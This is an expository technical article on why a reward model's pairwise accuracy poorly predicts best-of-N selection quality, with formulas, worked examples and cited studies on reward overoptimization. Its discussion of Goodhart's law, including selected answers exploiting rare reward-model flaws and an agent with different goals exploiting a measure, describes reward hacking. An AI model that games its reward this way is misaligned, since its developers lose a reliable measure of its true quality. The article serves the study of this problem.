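# Why a Reward Model's Pairwise Accuracy Poorly Predicts Its Performance Under Heavy Selection

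## Reward models, pairwise accuracy and choosing the best of many answers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number rating how good the answer is. Developers of language models use it in place of human judgement because human comparisons are slow and expensive, while a reward model can score as many answers as the available computing power allows. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher. A much simpler use is to generate many answers to one prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score.

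Even a good reward model's score is only a proxy for an answer's true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, called the two quantities proxy reward and gold reward. They needed far more measurements than they could afford to buy from human labellers, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the gold standard. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. This setup is artificial because the gold score is itself a network's output, but it lets experimenters look up the gold score of any answer. In other work the gold standard is human judgement, or a check that a maths answer is right or that a program passes its tests.

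### Training on pairs

Reward models are trained on comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early example, showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and trained a reward model to predict the log odds that people would prefer a given summary. A reward model is usually an existing language model with a small added final layer that outputs a single number.

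To turn two scores into a prediction about which answer a person will choose, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives A an 82% chance of winning. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down. The push is strongest when the model assigned the chosen answer a low probability.

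The scores enter the formula only through their difference. Had the two answers scored 102.0 and 100.5, the prediction and the loss would be exactly the same. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, puts it as a rule: "Only score differences matter". The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about cooking and nothing to answers about law, and no training pair would ever expose it, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. So a score of 3 on one prompt and a score of 3 on another need not mean the same thing. (Gao and colleagues had to recentre their models' scores before they could plot them on a common scale.)

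### Pairwise accuracy

The standard measure of a trained reward model's quality is pairwise accuracy. This is the fraction of answer pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher, measured on pairs that it did not see in training and for which the better answer is known.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark of reward models' pairwise accuracy. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and its accuracy is the percentage of items on which the chosen answer scores higher. Guessing gets 50%. A public leaderboard ranked the models by their average over sections such as chat, safety and reasoning. In the paper, the top five models scored 89.0, 85.7, 83.6, 81.6 and 81.4.

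Accuracy ignores the size of the score difference between two answers, which the training loss uses. Suppose that in four held-out pairs, the better answer's score minus the worse one's is 1.5, 0.1, 3.0 and −0.2. Three of the four differences are positive, so accuracy is 75%. If the 3.0 shrinks to 0.01, accuracy is still 75%, but the loss goes up. There is a case for measuring only the order of the scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that if comparisons are the only access anyone has to the true reward, it is unclear that a meaningful numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. Its proposed error measure is also pairwise, with a half penalty when one reward function has a tie and the other does not.

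A reward model's accuracy also depends on the pairs used to measure it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy for a given prompt and distribution of answer pairs. They warn that a benchmark figure may mislead when the answers a reward model scores in use differ substantially from the benchmark's. One group of RewardBench pairs compares answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, whereas a reward model in use mostly has to distinguish between answers that a single language model gave to the same prompt.

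Benchmarks have since become harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new human prompts, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. *RMGAP* (2026), which covers 24 model configurations of up to 685 billion parameters, reports pairwise accuracy and a stricter measure called "best-of-N accuracy", which counts an item as correct only if the preferred answer outscores every listed alternative. Because the list of answers is fixed, this measure doesn't test how well a reward model chooses among hundreds of newly sampled ones.

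### Best-of-N

Drawing fresh answers is what best-of-N sampling does. The procedure is short:

1. Give the language model a prompt and sample N answers independently.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and throw the others away.

Choosing the best of N answers does not change the language model. With N = 1 it is ordinary sampling, and a larger N means harder selection on the score, or more selection pressure.

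When answers are either right or wrong, sampling more of them raises the chance of getting a correct one. If a single answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time, which has a 97% chance of producing a correct answer within 10 tries. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 99.5% chance within 50. A perfect reward model would always pick a correct answer if there was one. Real reward models make mistakes, and the handbook's rule of thumb is that somewhere beyond 64 to 256 samples, these mistakes outweigh the benefit of more samples and accuracy levels off or drops.

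Developers use best-of-N at run time to choose the answer that the user sees. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, was an early example. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the best-of-64 version of WebGPT outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Even best-of-4 improved performance significantly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

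Developers also use the same procedure to filter training data, where it is usually called rejection sampling. They generate N answers to each of many prompts, keep the best-scoring ones, and fine-tune the language model on those. The developers of Llama 2 Chat did this, as did Anthropic in its early work on assistants. The prompt-specific constant in the scores can cause trouble here if answers to different prompts are compared. Lambert gives a small example with five prompts and four answers each. Keeping the top answer for each prompt gives five training examples, one per prompt. Keeping the five highest scores in the whole table gives two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. The reward model's training provides no basis for comparing scores between prompts. Taking the best answer within each prompt avoids the problem, because adding a constant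 to all N scores doesn't change which is highest.

Best-of-N can also supply the next round of preference pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes the common practice of pairing the top answer with either a random one of the others or the worst. When N = 2, both methods produce the ordinary pair.

The size of N varies with its use. For filtering training data, Lambert's course suggests 10 to 30 answers per prompt or more. Researchers have used larger values. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) includes best-of-64 on 500 maths problems, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, generated 256 answers to every problem in two mathematics benchmarks. Gao and colleagues went up to 1,000 and then, to test a prediction, to 60,000.

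### How far selection moves the model

The number of samples, N, is a poor guide to how much selection has changed the output. Researchers instead use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Each answer the new procedure returns has a probability under that procedure and a probability under the original model. The KL divergence is the average, over those answers, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An answer that the procedure makes ten times as likely contributes log 10, about 2.3 nats, to the average. If nothing changes, the divergence is zero.

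For best-of-N the standard formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Picking the best of N answers is roughly like sampling only from the top 1/N of the original model's answers. Restricting the model this way gives a KL divergence from the original of exactly log N nats. This is only an approximation for best-of-N because the best of N answers does not always fall in the top 1/N.

If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the original model's answers, best-of-N returns it N × u^(N−1) times as often as the original model does, because it can turn up in any of the N draws and the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. The logarithm of that ratio is log N + (N − 1) log u. Among best-of-N winners, log u averages −1/N, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log N − (N − 1)/N, which is the exact formula.

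| N | log N | (N − 1)/N | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 1.00 | 5.9 |

The compute needed for sampling grows in proportion to N, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from 256 samples to 1,024 quadruples the compute and adds 1.4 nats. Reaching 10 nats, roughly where OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs on tasks such as summarization began to lose true quality, would take about 60,000 samples. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so the same number of nats does not mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

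Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although papers had quoted it for years as an exact equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples. That is usually a safe assumption for a paragraph of free text, but not for a yes-or-no question.

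The formula does not depend on the reward model. At N = 256, a reward model that assigns every possible answer a fixed random score would move the output by the same 4.5 nats as the best reward model on the leaderboard, but the answers would be no better on average than without selection.

### The puzzle

A developer who wants to run best-of-256 has to choose a reward model, and the available measure is pairwise accuracy. Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy give about the same results at N = 2, but their results can differ when N is in the hundreds. As N grows, the answers may keep improving with one model and stall or get worse with the other.

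*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses selection among answers that are either right or wrong. Under its formulas, two reward models can have exactly the same probability of scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one, yet as the number of answers N grows, one model's probability of selecting a correct answer approaches 1 while the other's approaches 0.

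Results in practice are better than that. Malik and colleagues report that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlates highly with performance in later use, and Gui and colleagues found that outright failures were rare in the real collections of answers they examined. But in one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, true quality fell at large N even though the scores had a rank accuracy of 0.828. Such a simulation has no separate benchmark with unrepresentative answers, so a mismatch between test pairs and sampled answers cannot be the whole explanation.

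## Why accuracy fixes the best of two and leaves the best of 256 open

Best-of-2 is a pairwise comparison. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a reward model selects the one it scores higher. If answers are simply right or wrong, the result depends only on how often the language model is right and how often the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one. These two rates barely constrain the result of best-of-256.

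### Two answers

Suppose the language model gets a prompt right with probability p. Two independent answers are both right with probability p², and then any choice succeeds. They are both wrong with probability (1 − p)², and then no choice does. That leaves the cases with one right answer and one wrong one, which have probability 2p(1 − p). Here best-of-2 succeeds exactly when the reward model scores the right answer higher, and the frequency of that is its pairwise accuracy. So

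best-of-2 success = p² + 2p(1 − p) × accuracy

If a single answer is correct with probability p = 0.5 and the reward model's pairwise accuracy is 0.729, the answer it selects from two is correct with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.729, or about 0.61. The gain over a single answer is p(1 − p) × (2 × accuracy − 1), so a second answer helps only if accuracy is above 50%, as Yano and colleagues also observe.

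The formula applies to a single prompt, and its accuracy term refers to the language model's own answers to that prompt. Accuracy measured on other pairs can mislead even at N = 2. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of a prompt with four candidate answers, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If the scoring model gives all four the same top score, the choice between them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The scores can still correlate well with quality over the whole dataset, because the scoring model may separate easy prompts from hard ones, but this doesn't help best-of-N choose between answers to the same prompt.

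Two reward models with the same average accuracy over prompts can differ in best-of-2 success. Suppose one prompt has p = 0.5 and another has p = 0.95. A reward model with accuracy 0.9 on the harder prompt and 0.6 on the easier one has an average best-of-2 success of 0.83. If the two accuracies are swapped, their average is still 0.75, but success drops to 0.77. The easier prompt rarely produces a mixed pair, so accuracy there has little effect on success. A tester who samples pairs the way best-of-2 does, and counts only the mixed ones, gives each prompt the right weight.

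If quality comes in degrees, accuracy doesn't fully determine the result even at N = 2. Ranking a pair wrongly loses the difference in quality between the two answers, which may be tiny or huge. If mistakes are equally common on close and lopsided pairs, the gain over a single answer is (accuracy − 0.5) times the average difference in quality within a pair. Otherwise, two reward models with equal accuracy can give different results. Accuracy predicts results best when answers are simply right or wrong, so most of the argument below uses that case.

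### The quality-by-rank curve

For larger N, it helps to use only the ranking of answers by score. An answer's score quantile u is the fraction of the language model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at quantile u. If each answer is either right or wrong, Q(0.99) is the share of correct answers around the 99th percentile of scores.

If scores don't tie, the quantile of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-N multiplies the frequency of answers at quantile u by N × u^(N−1), the factor behind the KL formula. Adding up over all quantiles,

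best-of-N quality = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used this change from scores to quantiles to study when selection backfires, and Gui and colleagues give a full proof of the identity. It also holds for an average over prompts, if Q(u) is the average of the prompts' curves. (Real scores do tie. For the median combination of task and reward model in one collection that Gui and colleagues analysed, 73% of prompts had at least one tie among 32 answers. Giving tied answers the average quality of their group takes care of this, since it matches choosing among them at random.)

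Best-of-N performance depends on the reward model only through Q(u), and N sets how much weight each part of that curve gets. At N = 1 the weight is uniform, so the result is the average of the curve, which is p. At N = 2 the weight is 2u, and the top 1% of the ranking gets 2% of the total. At N = 64 the top 1% gets about half the weight, and at N = 256 it gets 92%.

Pairwise accuracy corresponds to the N = 2 weighting. Together, p and the accuracy determine the plain average of Q(u) and its average under the weight 2u, but neither average puts much weight on the top 1%. Test pairs also rarely compare two answers from the top 1%. If pairs are drawn at random from the language model's answers, only one in 10,000 has both members there. With 256 candidates, however, the winner and the runner-up usually both come from the top 1%.

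For right-or-wrong answers, pairwise accuracy equals the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines the AUROC as the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. The curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong ones, as the threshold moves down the score range. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the shape of this curve determines best-of-N accuracy exactly, but very different curves can have the same area. At large N, best-of-N accuracy depends on the part of the curve where the threshold is so high that almost no answers pass.

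Dorner and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to predict best-of-N results at large N from results at small N. After N answers, another answer changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner, which is usually within about 1/N of the top. Its effect then depends on whether Q(u) rises or falls in that region. Measurements at N = 4 and N = 8 therefore give little information about the slope of Q(u) near the 99.6th percentile, which matters at N = 256.

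Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, best-of-N quality changes direction no more often than Q(u) does. If Q(u) never falls, extra candidates never lower quality on average, but a good accuracy figure doesn't establish that Q(u) never falls. Khalaf and colleagues state a less careful version of the theorem, in which true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. This holds when Q(u) itself changes direction at most once, but not in general. Suppose 30% of answers are correct in the lower half of the ranking, 80% from there to the 99th percentile, 20% from there to the 99.99th, and 90% above that. The selected answer is then correct with probability 0.54 at N = 1, 0.75 at N = 8, 0.25 at N = 300 and 0.90 at N = 50,000.

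### Equal accuracy, unequal results

With p = 0.5 and accuracy 0.729 as before, best-of-256 can fail almost always or succeed almost always. Suppose the top 2% of a reward model's scores all belong to wrong answers. These are 4% of the wrong answers, and the model misranks every right-wrong pair that includes one of them, which is 4% of all such pairs. If its accuracy on the remaining pairs is about 0.76, its overall accuracy is still 0.729. The chance that at least one of 256 candidates lands in the top 2% is 99.4%, so best-of-256 succeeds less than 1% of the time. If the top 2% of scores instead all belong to right answers and accuracy on the remaining pairs is about 0.72, overall accuracy is again 0.729, but best-of-256 succeeds more than 99% of the time.

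Nobody expects a real reward model to look like that, but ordinary bell curves can produce a large gap as well. In the following example half the answers are correct, and the two reward models differ only in which scores are more spread out:

- Model A gives correct answers scores from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.3, and wrong answers scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
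- Model B has the same means with the spreads exchanged, so correct answers have standard deviation 1 and wrong ones 1.3.

In both models, the difference between the scores of a random correct answer and a random wrong one has mean 1 and variance 1.3² + 1². Both models therefore have a pairwise accuracy of 0.729 and the same best-of-2 success rate.

| N | Success with model A | Success with model B |
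|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 0.995 | 0.64 |

At N = 16, models A and B are 20 points apart. At N = 256, model A is close to certainty, while model B has become worse because the wider distribution produces a growing share of the extreme scores. The difference between the models appears in their quality-by-rank curves.

| Score quantile u | Q(u), model A | Q(u), model B |
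|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.61 |

Overall, model B ranks answers as well as model A does. Almost all the answers it scores around the 1st percentile are wrong, so a very low score from model B is as trustworthy as a very high score from model A. Each model's curve is the other's turned upside down and read from the opposite end. Pairwise accuracy gives equal credit for recognizing bad answers and good ones, but recognizing bad answers barely helps in best-of-256 selection. Model B would therefore be better than model A for throwing out the worst 1% of a dataset, but worse for picking one answer out of 256.

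Model B is the more realistic of the two. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance.

### Flaws too rare for accuracy to register

A reward model may rank nearly all answers sensibly and have a flaw only among its very highest scores. Gui and colleagues bound the effect of such a flaw. If two quality-by-rank curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction d of scores, their best-of-N results differ by at most

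(best possible quality − worst possible quality) × (1 − (1 − d)^N)

The expression 1 − (1 − d)^N is the chance that at least one of N answers is in the top fraction d. If none is, the flaw can't affect the choice. The bound can't be tightened in general, because a flaw that lowers quality by a constant amount throughout the top fraction reduces the chosen answer's expected quality by exactly that amount times 1 − (1 − d)^N.

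For a flaw in the top thousandth (d = 0.001), the factor is 0.2% at N = 2, 1.6% at N = 16, 23% at N = 256, and 63% at N = 1,000.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but contains something that earns it an enormous score, such as a format that was common among the preferred answers in the reward model's training data. If half of all answers are wrong, these flawed answers make up one in 500 wrong answers and appear in one in 500 right-wrong pairs, so they lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On a test set of 3,000 pairs, an accuracy near 73% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. A developer running best-of-16 would rarely see a flawed answer, but with 1,000 candidates, one would win most of the time.

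Even if best-of-N results improve up to some large N, they may still get worse beyond it. Gui and colleagues prove that for any tested range of N, there is another quality-by-rank curve, with a sufficiently rare flaw, that gives nearly the same results within the range but eventually does no better than random choice.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a related bound for verifiers that only accept or reject an answer. The system samples N answers and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. False acceptances lower its success rate by at most N times the average false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They therefore make little difference when N is small, but success levels off when N is large.

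The ceiling can be low even when pairwise accuracy is high. Suppose a lenient verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, while a strict verifier accepts 89% of correct answers and no wrong ones. Counting ties as half, both have a pairwise accuracy of 94.5%. On a hard problem that the language model solves 1% of the time, just over half of the answers the lenient verifier accepts are wrong. With 256 samples, the system succeeds about 47% of the time using the lenient verifier and about 90% using the strict one. More samples would bring the success rate with the strict verifier closer to 100%, but the rate with the lenient verifier is already near its ceiling.

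### How far a small average error can grow

The weight N u^(N−1) never exceeds N, so best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as under the original language model. If a reward model's errors are concentrated in the answers that selection makes more likely, the average error can also grow by up to a factor of N.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a guarantee for best-of-N. They measure a reward model by its mean squared error ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true quality over the language model's own answers. They then compare best-of-N with some better language model and ask how far its average quality falls short, a quantity known as regret. Once N is large enough, and up to a constant factor,

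regret ≤ R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

Here R is the highest possible quality, and C measures how much more often the better model produces its answers than the original model produces those same answers. As N grows, the term divided by N shrinks because sampling turns up better candidates, while the square-root term grows because selection concentrates on the reward model's errors. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the typical error ε is 0.01, the square root is 0.014 at N = 2 and 0.16 at N = 256. At N = 10,000 it reaches 1, which is the full range of quality, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

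An upper bound may be loose, so Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret does grow like √(N ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. The errors in these cases are on answers so rare that they turn up only when N is large. A real reward model need not have its errors there, but knowing its average error doesn't rule this out. In an experiment on grade-school maths problems, Huang and colleagues saw best-of-N accuracy rise and then fall as N grew, with several language models.

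A reward model can have perfect pairwise accuracy but a large mean squared error if its scores are on the wrong scale. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* gives a bound based on pairwise error instead, which is one minus accuracy when there are no ties. It measures success by win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than a fresh answer from the original model. Its bound on the win rate lost to reward model errors is, up to a logarithmic factor, N times the pairwise error. A win rate can't drop by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing by N = 5 at 80% accuracy, or by N = 20 at 95%. For the bound to be informative at N = 256, the reward model would have to rank more than 99.6% of pairs correctly, while the top score in the original RewardBench paper was 89.0.

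However, the same paper proves that with a well-chosen N, no other way of selecting from the samples has a substantially better worst-case guarantee on win rate than best-of-N. As a safeguard, it proposes fixing a number M in advance and picking at random from the samples whose scores are in the top 1/M. Drawing more samples then makes the cutoff more precise but not stricter, so selection can increase the reward model's errors by a factor of at most M. Choosing M well still takes some knowledge of how the reward model behaves among the highest-scoring samples.

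### Determining the result and predicting it

Accuracy is still useful. A reward model with more parameters or better training data will probably rank answers better at every level of quality, including the top. If so, accuracy and best-of-256 results will tend to rise together, and a developer who picks the more accurate model will usually do well.

Accuracy can predict how well a reward model performs at N = 256 without determining it. If accuracy determined performance, any two reward models with equal accuracy on the same answers would perform equally, and models A and B are a counterexample. A constructed example like this can't refute the claim that accuracy predicts performance among the reward models people actually train, because that depends on which kinds of errors are common. Gui and colleagues describe their theoretical point as "non-identifiability, not non-correlation". In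 their tests on real reward models, the ones that failed at the top of the ranking also had low rank accuracy.

In one simulation, the reward model had a rank accuracy of 0.828, and its scores were noisiest for bad answers. True quality, which could range from −1.73 to 1.73, peaked at N = 32 candidates and had fallen by 0.6 at N = 512.

When reward models range in accuracy from 50% to 90%, a developer can use even a rough correlation between accuracy and performance to identify the very poor ones. The correlation helps much less in choosing between two models at 81% and 83%, because a difference in the shape of Q(u) near the top can easily outweigh two points of accuracy.

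Accuracy would determine the result if reward models' errors differed only in size, not in shape. For a given set of answers, each accuracy would then correspond to one amount of noise, and so to one curve Q(u).

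## The case in which accuracy would be enough: normally distributed errors

Suppose that the quality of a language model's answers to a prompt is normally distributed, and that the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Score and quality are then jointly normal, and their correlation r fully describes how well the reward model ranks answers. It ranges from 0 when the scores are pure noise to 1 when they contain no error. Under these assumptions, pairwise accuracy determines r, and r determines how much best-of-N improves quality at every N.

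### From accuracy to correlation

The link between accuracy and correlation is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Let x be the difference in quality between two random answers to the prompt, and y the difference in their scores, both rescaled to have standard deviation 1. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when x and y have the same sign. Because x and y are jointly normal, y = r × x + √(1 − r²) × w, where r is the correlation between x and y, and w is a standard normal variable independent of x.

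We can plot each pair as a point with coordinates x and w. The points form a circular cloud, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The line x = 0 separates the pairs by which answer is better, and the line y = 0 separates them by which answer scores higher. The angle between the lines is arccos(r). The reward model misranks the pairs in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together span 2 arccos(r) of the circle's 2π radians. Accuracy is therefore 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals the expression above.

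Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock (2001), in *Kendall's Tau for Elliptical Distributions*, trace the arcsine relation to publications from 1889 and 1898. They state it for Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, or 2 × accuracy − 1. The argument above used the symmetry of the cloud and not its bell shape, and they show that, with slight changes, the relation holds for all elliptical distributions, including the normal. Scores that fit it therefore need not be normal.

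Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) started from the same assumptions in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and wrote accuracy as an integral. They computed the integral numerically because they judged it too complex to solve analytically, but it equals the arcsine formula.

Solving the formula for the correlation r gives r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a correlation of 0.59, 75% to 0.71, and 80% to 0.81.

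### From correlation to the quality of the selected answer

If quality and score are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, joint normality gives

quality = r × score + remainder

where the remainder is independent of the score and averages zero. Picking the answer with the highest score reveals nothing about its remainder, so the remainder still averages zero among the winners. The winning score is the largest of N standard normal draws. If M(N) is the expected value of that maximum, then

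expected gain in quality = r × M(N)

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, derive this result for a simplified model in which each answer is a normally distributed list of numerical features. Their reward model weighs the relevant features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones, which act as the noise. They present this setup as an aid to intuition, not as a realistic picture of language.

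The expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.83 for 256 and 3.25 for 1,024. Multiplying by r gives the gain over a single random answer, in standard deviations of quality:

| Pairwise accuracy | r | N = 2 | N = 16 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.33 | 1.04 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
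| 100% | 1 | 0.56 | 1.77 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

More selection always helps here, because M(N) keeps rising with N. The more accurate of two reward models also gives the larger gain at every N, and the ratio between their gains stays the same. A model with 80% accuracy gets 81% of the gain that perfect selection would give, whether N is 2 or 1,024.

Making up for a small difference in accuracy takes a lot of compute in this setting. The 70% model needs about 80 candidates to match what the 80% model achieves with 16, and roughly 12,000 to match what it achieves with 256. The number needed rises so steeply because M(N) grows very slowly. It never exceeds √(2 log N), though it approaches that value as N increases.

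The KL divergence of best-of-N also grows roughly like log N, so the gain in true quality is nearly proportional to √KL, with a slope of about 1.3 × r.

Like the best-of-2 formula, these formulas apply to one prompt at a time. If a reward model has 60% accuracy on one prompt and 90% on another, its average accuracy is 75%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. But its correlations on the two prompts are 0.31 and 0.95, which average 0.63. If quality varies equally on both prompts, the average gain at N = 256 is 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for a reward model with 75% accuracy on both.

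### Regressional Goodhart

Even in this favourable case, the winner's score overstates its quality. A high score can come from high quality or from an error that happens to raise the score, and the highest of 256 scores usually reflects both. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it.

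Gao and colleagues give a formula for the split. If the score is quality plus independent normal noise, the share of a score's excess over the average that reflects quality is, in expectation,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

This ratio equals r², which is one half at 75% accuracy. The best-scoring of 256 answers then scores about 4 standard deviations of quality above the average, of which 2 are real quality and 2 are noise. Only 35% of the excess is real quality at 70% accuracy, and about 65% is at 80% accuracy.

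Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It makes selection less productive than the scores suggest, but not harmful. As N grows, the selected answers keep getting better, even though the gap between score and quality widens. The shortfall from perfect selection also grows. At 75% accuracy, it rises from 0.17 standard deviations at N = 2 to 0.83 at N = 256. A widening gap between proxy and gold scores is therefore not enough to conclude that a developer has selected too hard.

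The classification has three other kinds:

- In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches extreme scores at which the relation between score and quality differs from the one observed among ordinary answers.
- In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to raise the measure and in doing so breaks its link with the goal, as when a writer pads an answer because good answers tend to be long.
- In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

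### Which conclusion depends on which premise

The argument has four premises, some more important than others: quality is normally distributed, error is normally distributed, the error has the same spread at every level of quality, and the test pairs resemble the candidates.

The assumption of **normal quality** matters least. If quality isn't normally distributed, the two formulas no longer hold exactly, but more selection still can't lower expected quality. Gui and colleagues prove this for any distribution of quality within fixed limits, as long as the error is normal with constant spread. As the score rises, expected quality rises at a rate equal to the variance of quality among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the error. Neither variance can be negative, so the quality-by-rank curve never falls.

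With normally distributed errors, accuracy also ranks reward models correctly on a given prompt. A less accurate model behaves like a more accurate one with extra noise added to its scores, and that noise can only make the choice worse. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, so that quality is far from normally distributed. Half are right, and a model's scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread. If this model has the same accuracy as models A and B, best-of-256 picks a right answer about 93% of the time, compared with 99.5% for model A and 64% for model B.

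**Equal spread** of errors across good and bad answers matters far more. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, with quality +1 and −1, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on good answers and 2 on bad ones. The model ranks 81% of good-bad pairs correctly. An answer that scores 2 is 3.7 times as likely to be good as bad. But an answer that scores 4 is twice as likely to be bad as good, and one that scores 5 is about 17 times as likely to be bad. This is because a good answer needs an error of four standard deviations to score 5, while a bad answer needs an error of only three.

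Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the errors are normal but their spread depends on quality, the selected answer's expected quality approaches the level where the spread is widest as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking at random. In one natural case, the spread is proportional to how far an answer's quality is from some neutral level. If the worst answers are further from that level than the best ones, selection converges on the worst.

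The simulation described earlier, with a rank accuracy of 0.828, was one of 12 in which the errors had unequal spreads. In six, the spread was about seven times as wide for the best answers as for the worst, and quality was highest at N = 512 in all six. In the other six, the spread was widest for the worst answers, and quality fell with more selection in four. The largest fall, 1.94, was more than half of the possible range and left the selected answers worse than random ones. Both conclusions therefore depend on equal spread. Without it, more selection can lower quality, and models with equal accuracy can perform differently, as models A and B do.

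Normally distributed error also keeps true quality from declining under heavier selection. Other error distributions can make true quality level off or fall, depending on how quickly very large errors become rare. Some are harmless, because Gao and colleagues' proof also covers noise of any shape that stays within narrow limits, as long as quality is normally distributed. The variance ratio then holds approximately.

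The premise that **the test pairs resemble the candidates** concerns how accuracy is measured. If they don't, more selection still helps, but the r calculated from accuracy will be wrong. Suppose a benchmark mixes answers from strong and weak language models, so that the standard deviation of quality is twice that among the candidates, while the reward model's error stays the same. A reward model with 70% accuracy on the candidates would then have 81% accuracy on the benchmark. Its developer would expect a gain of 2.3 standard deviations from best-of-256 and get 1.7.

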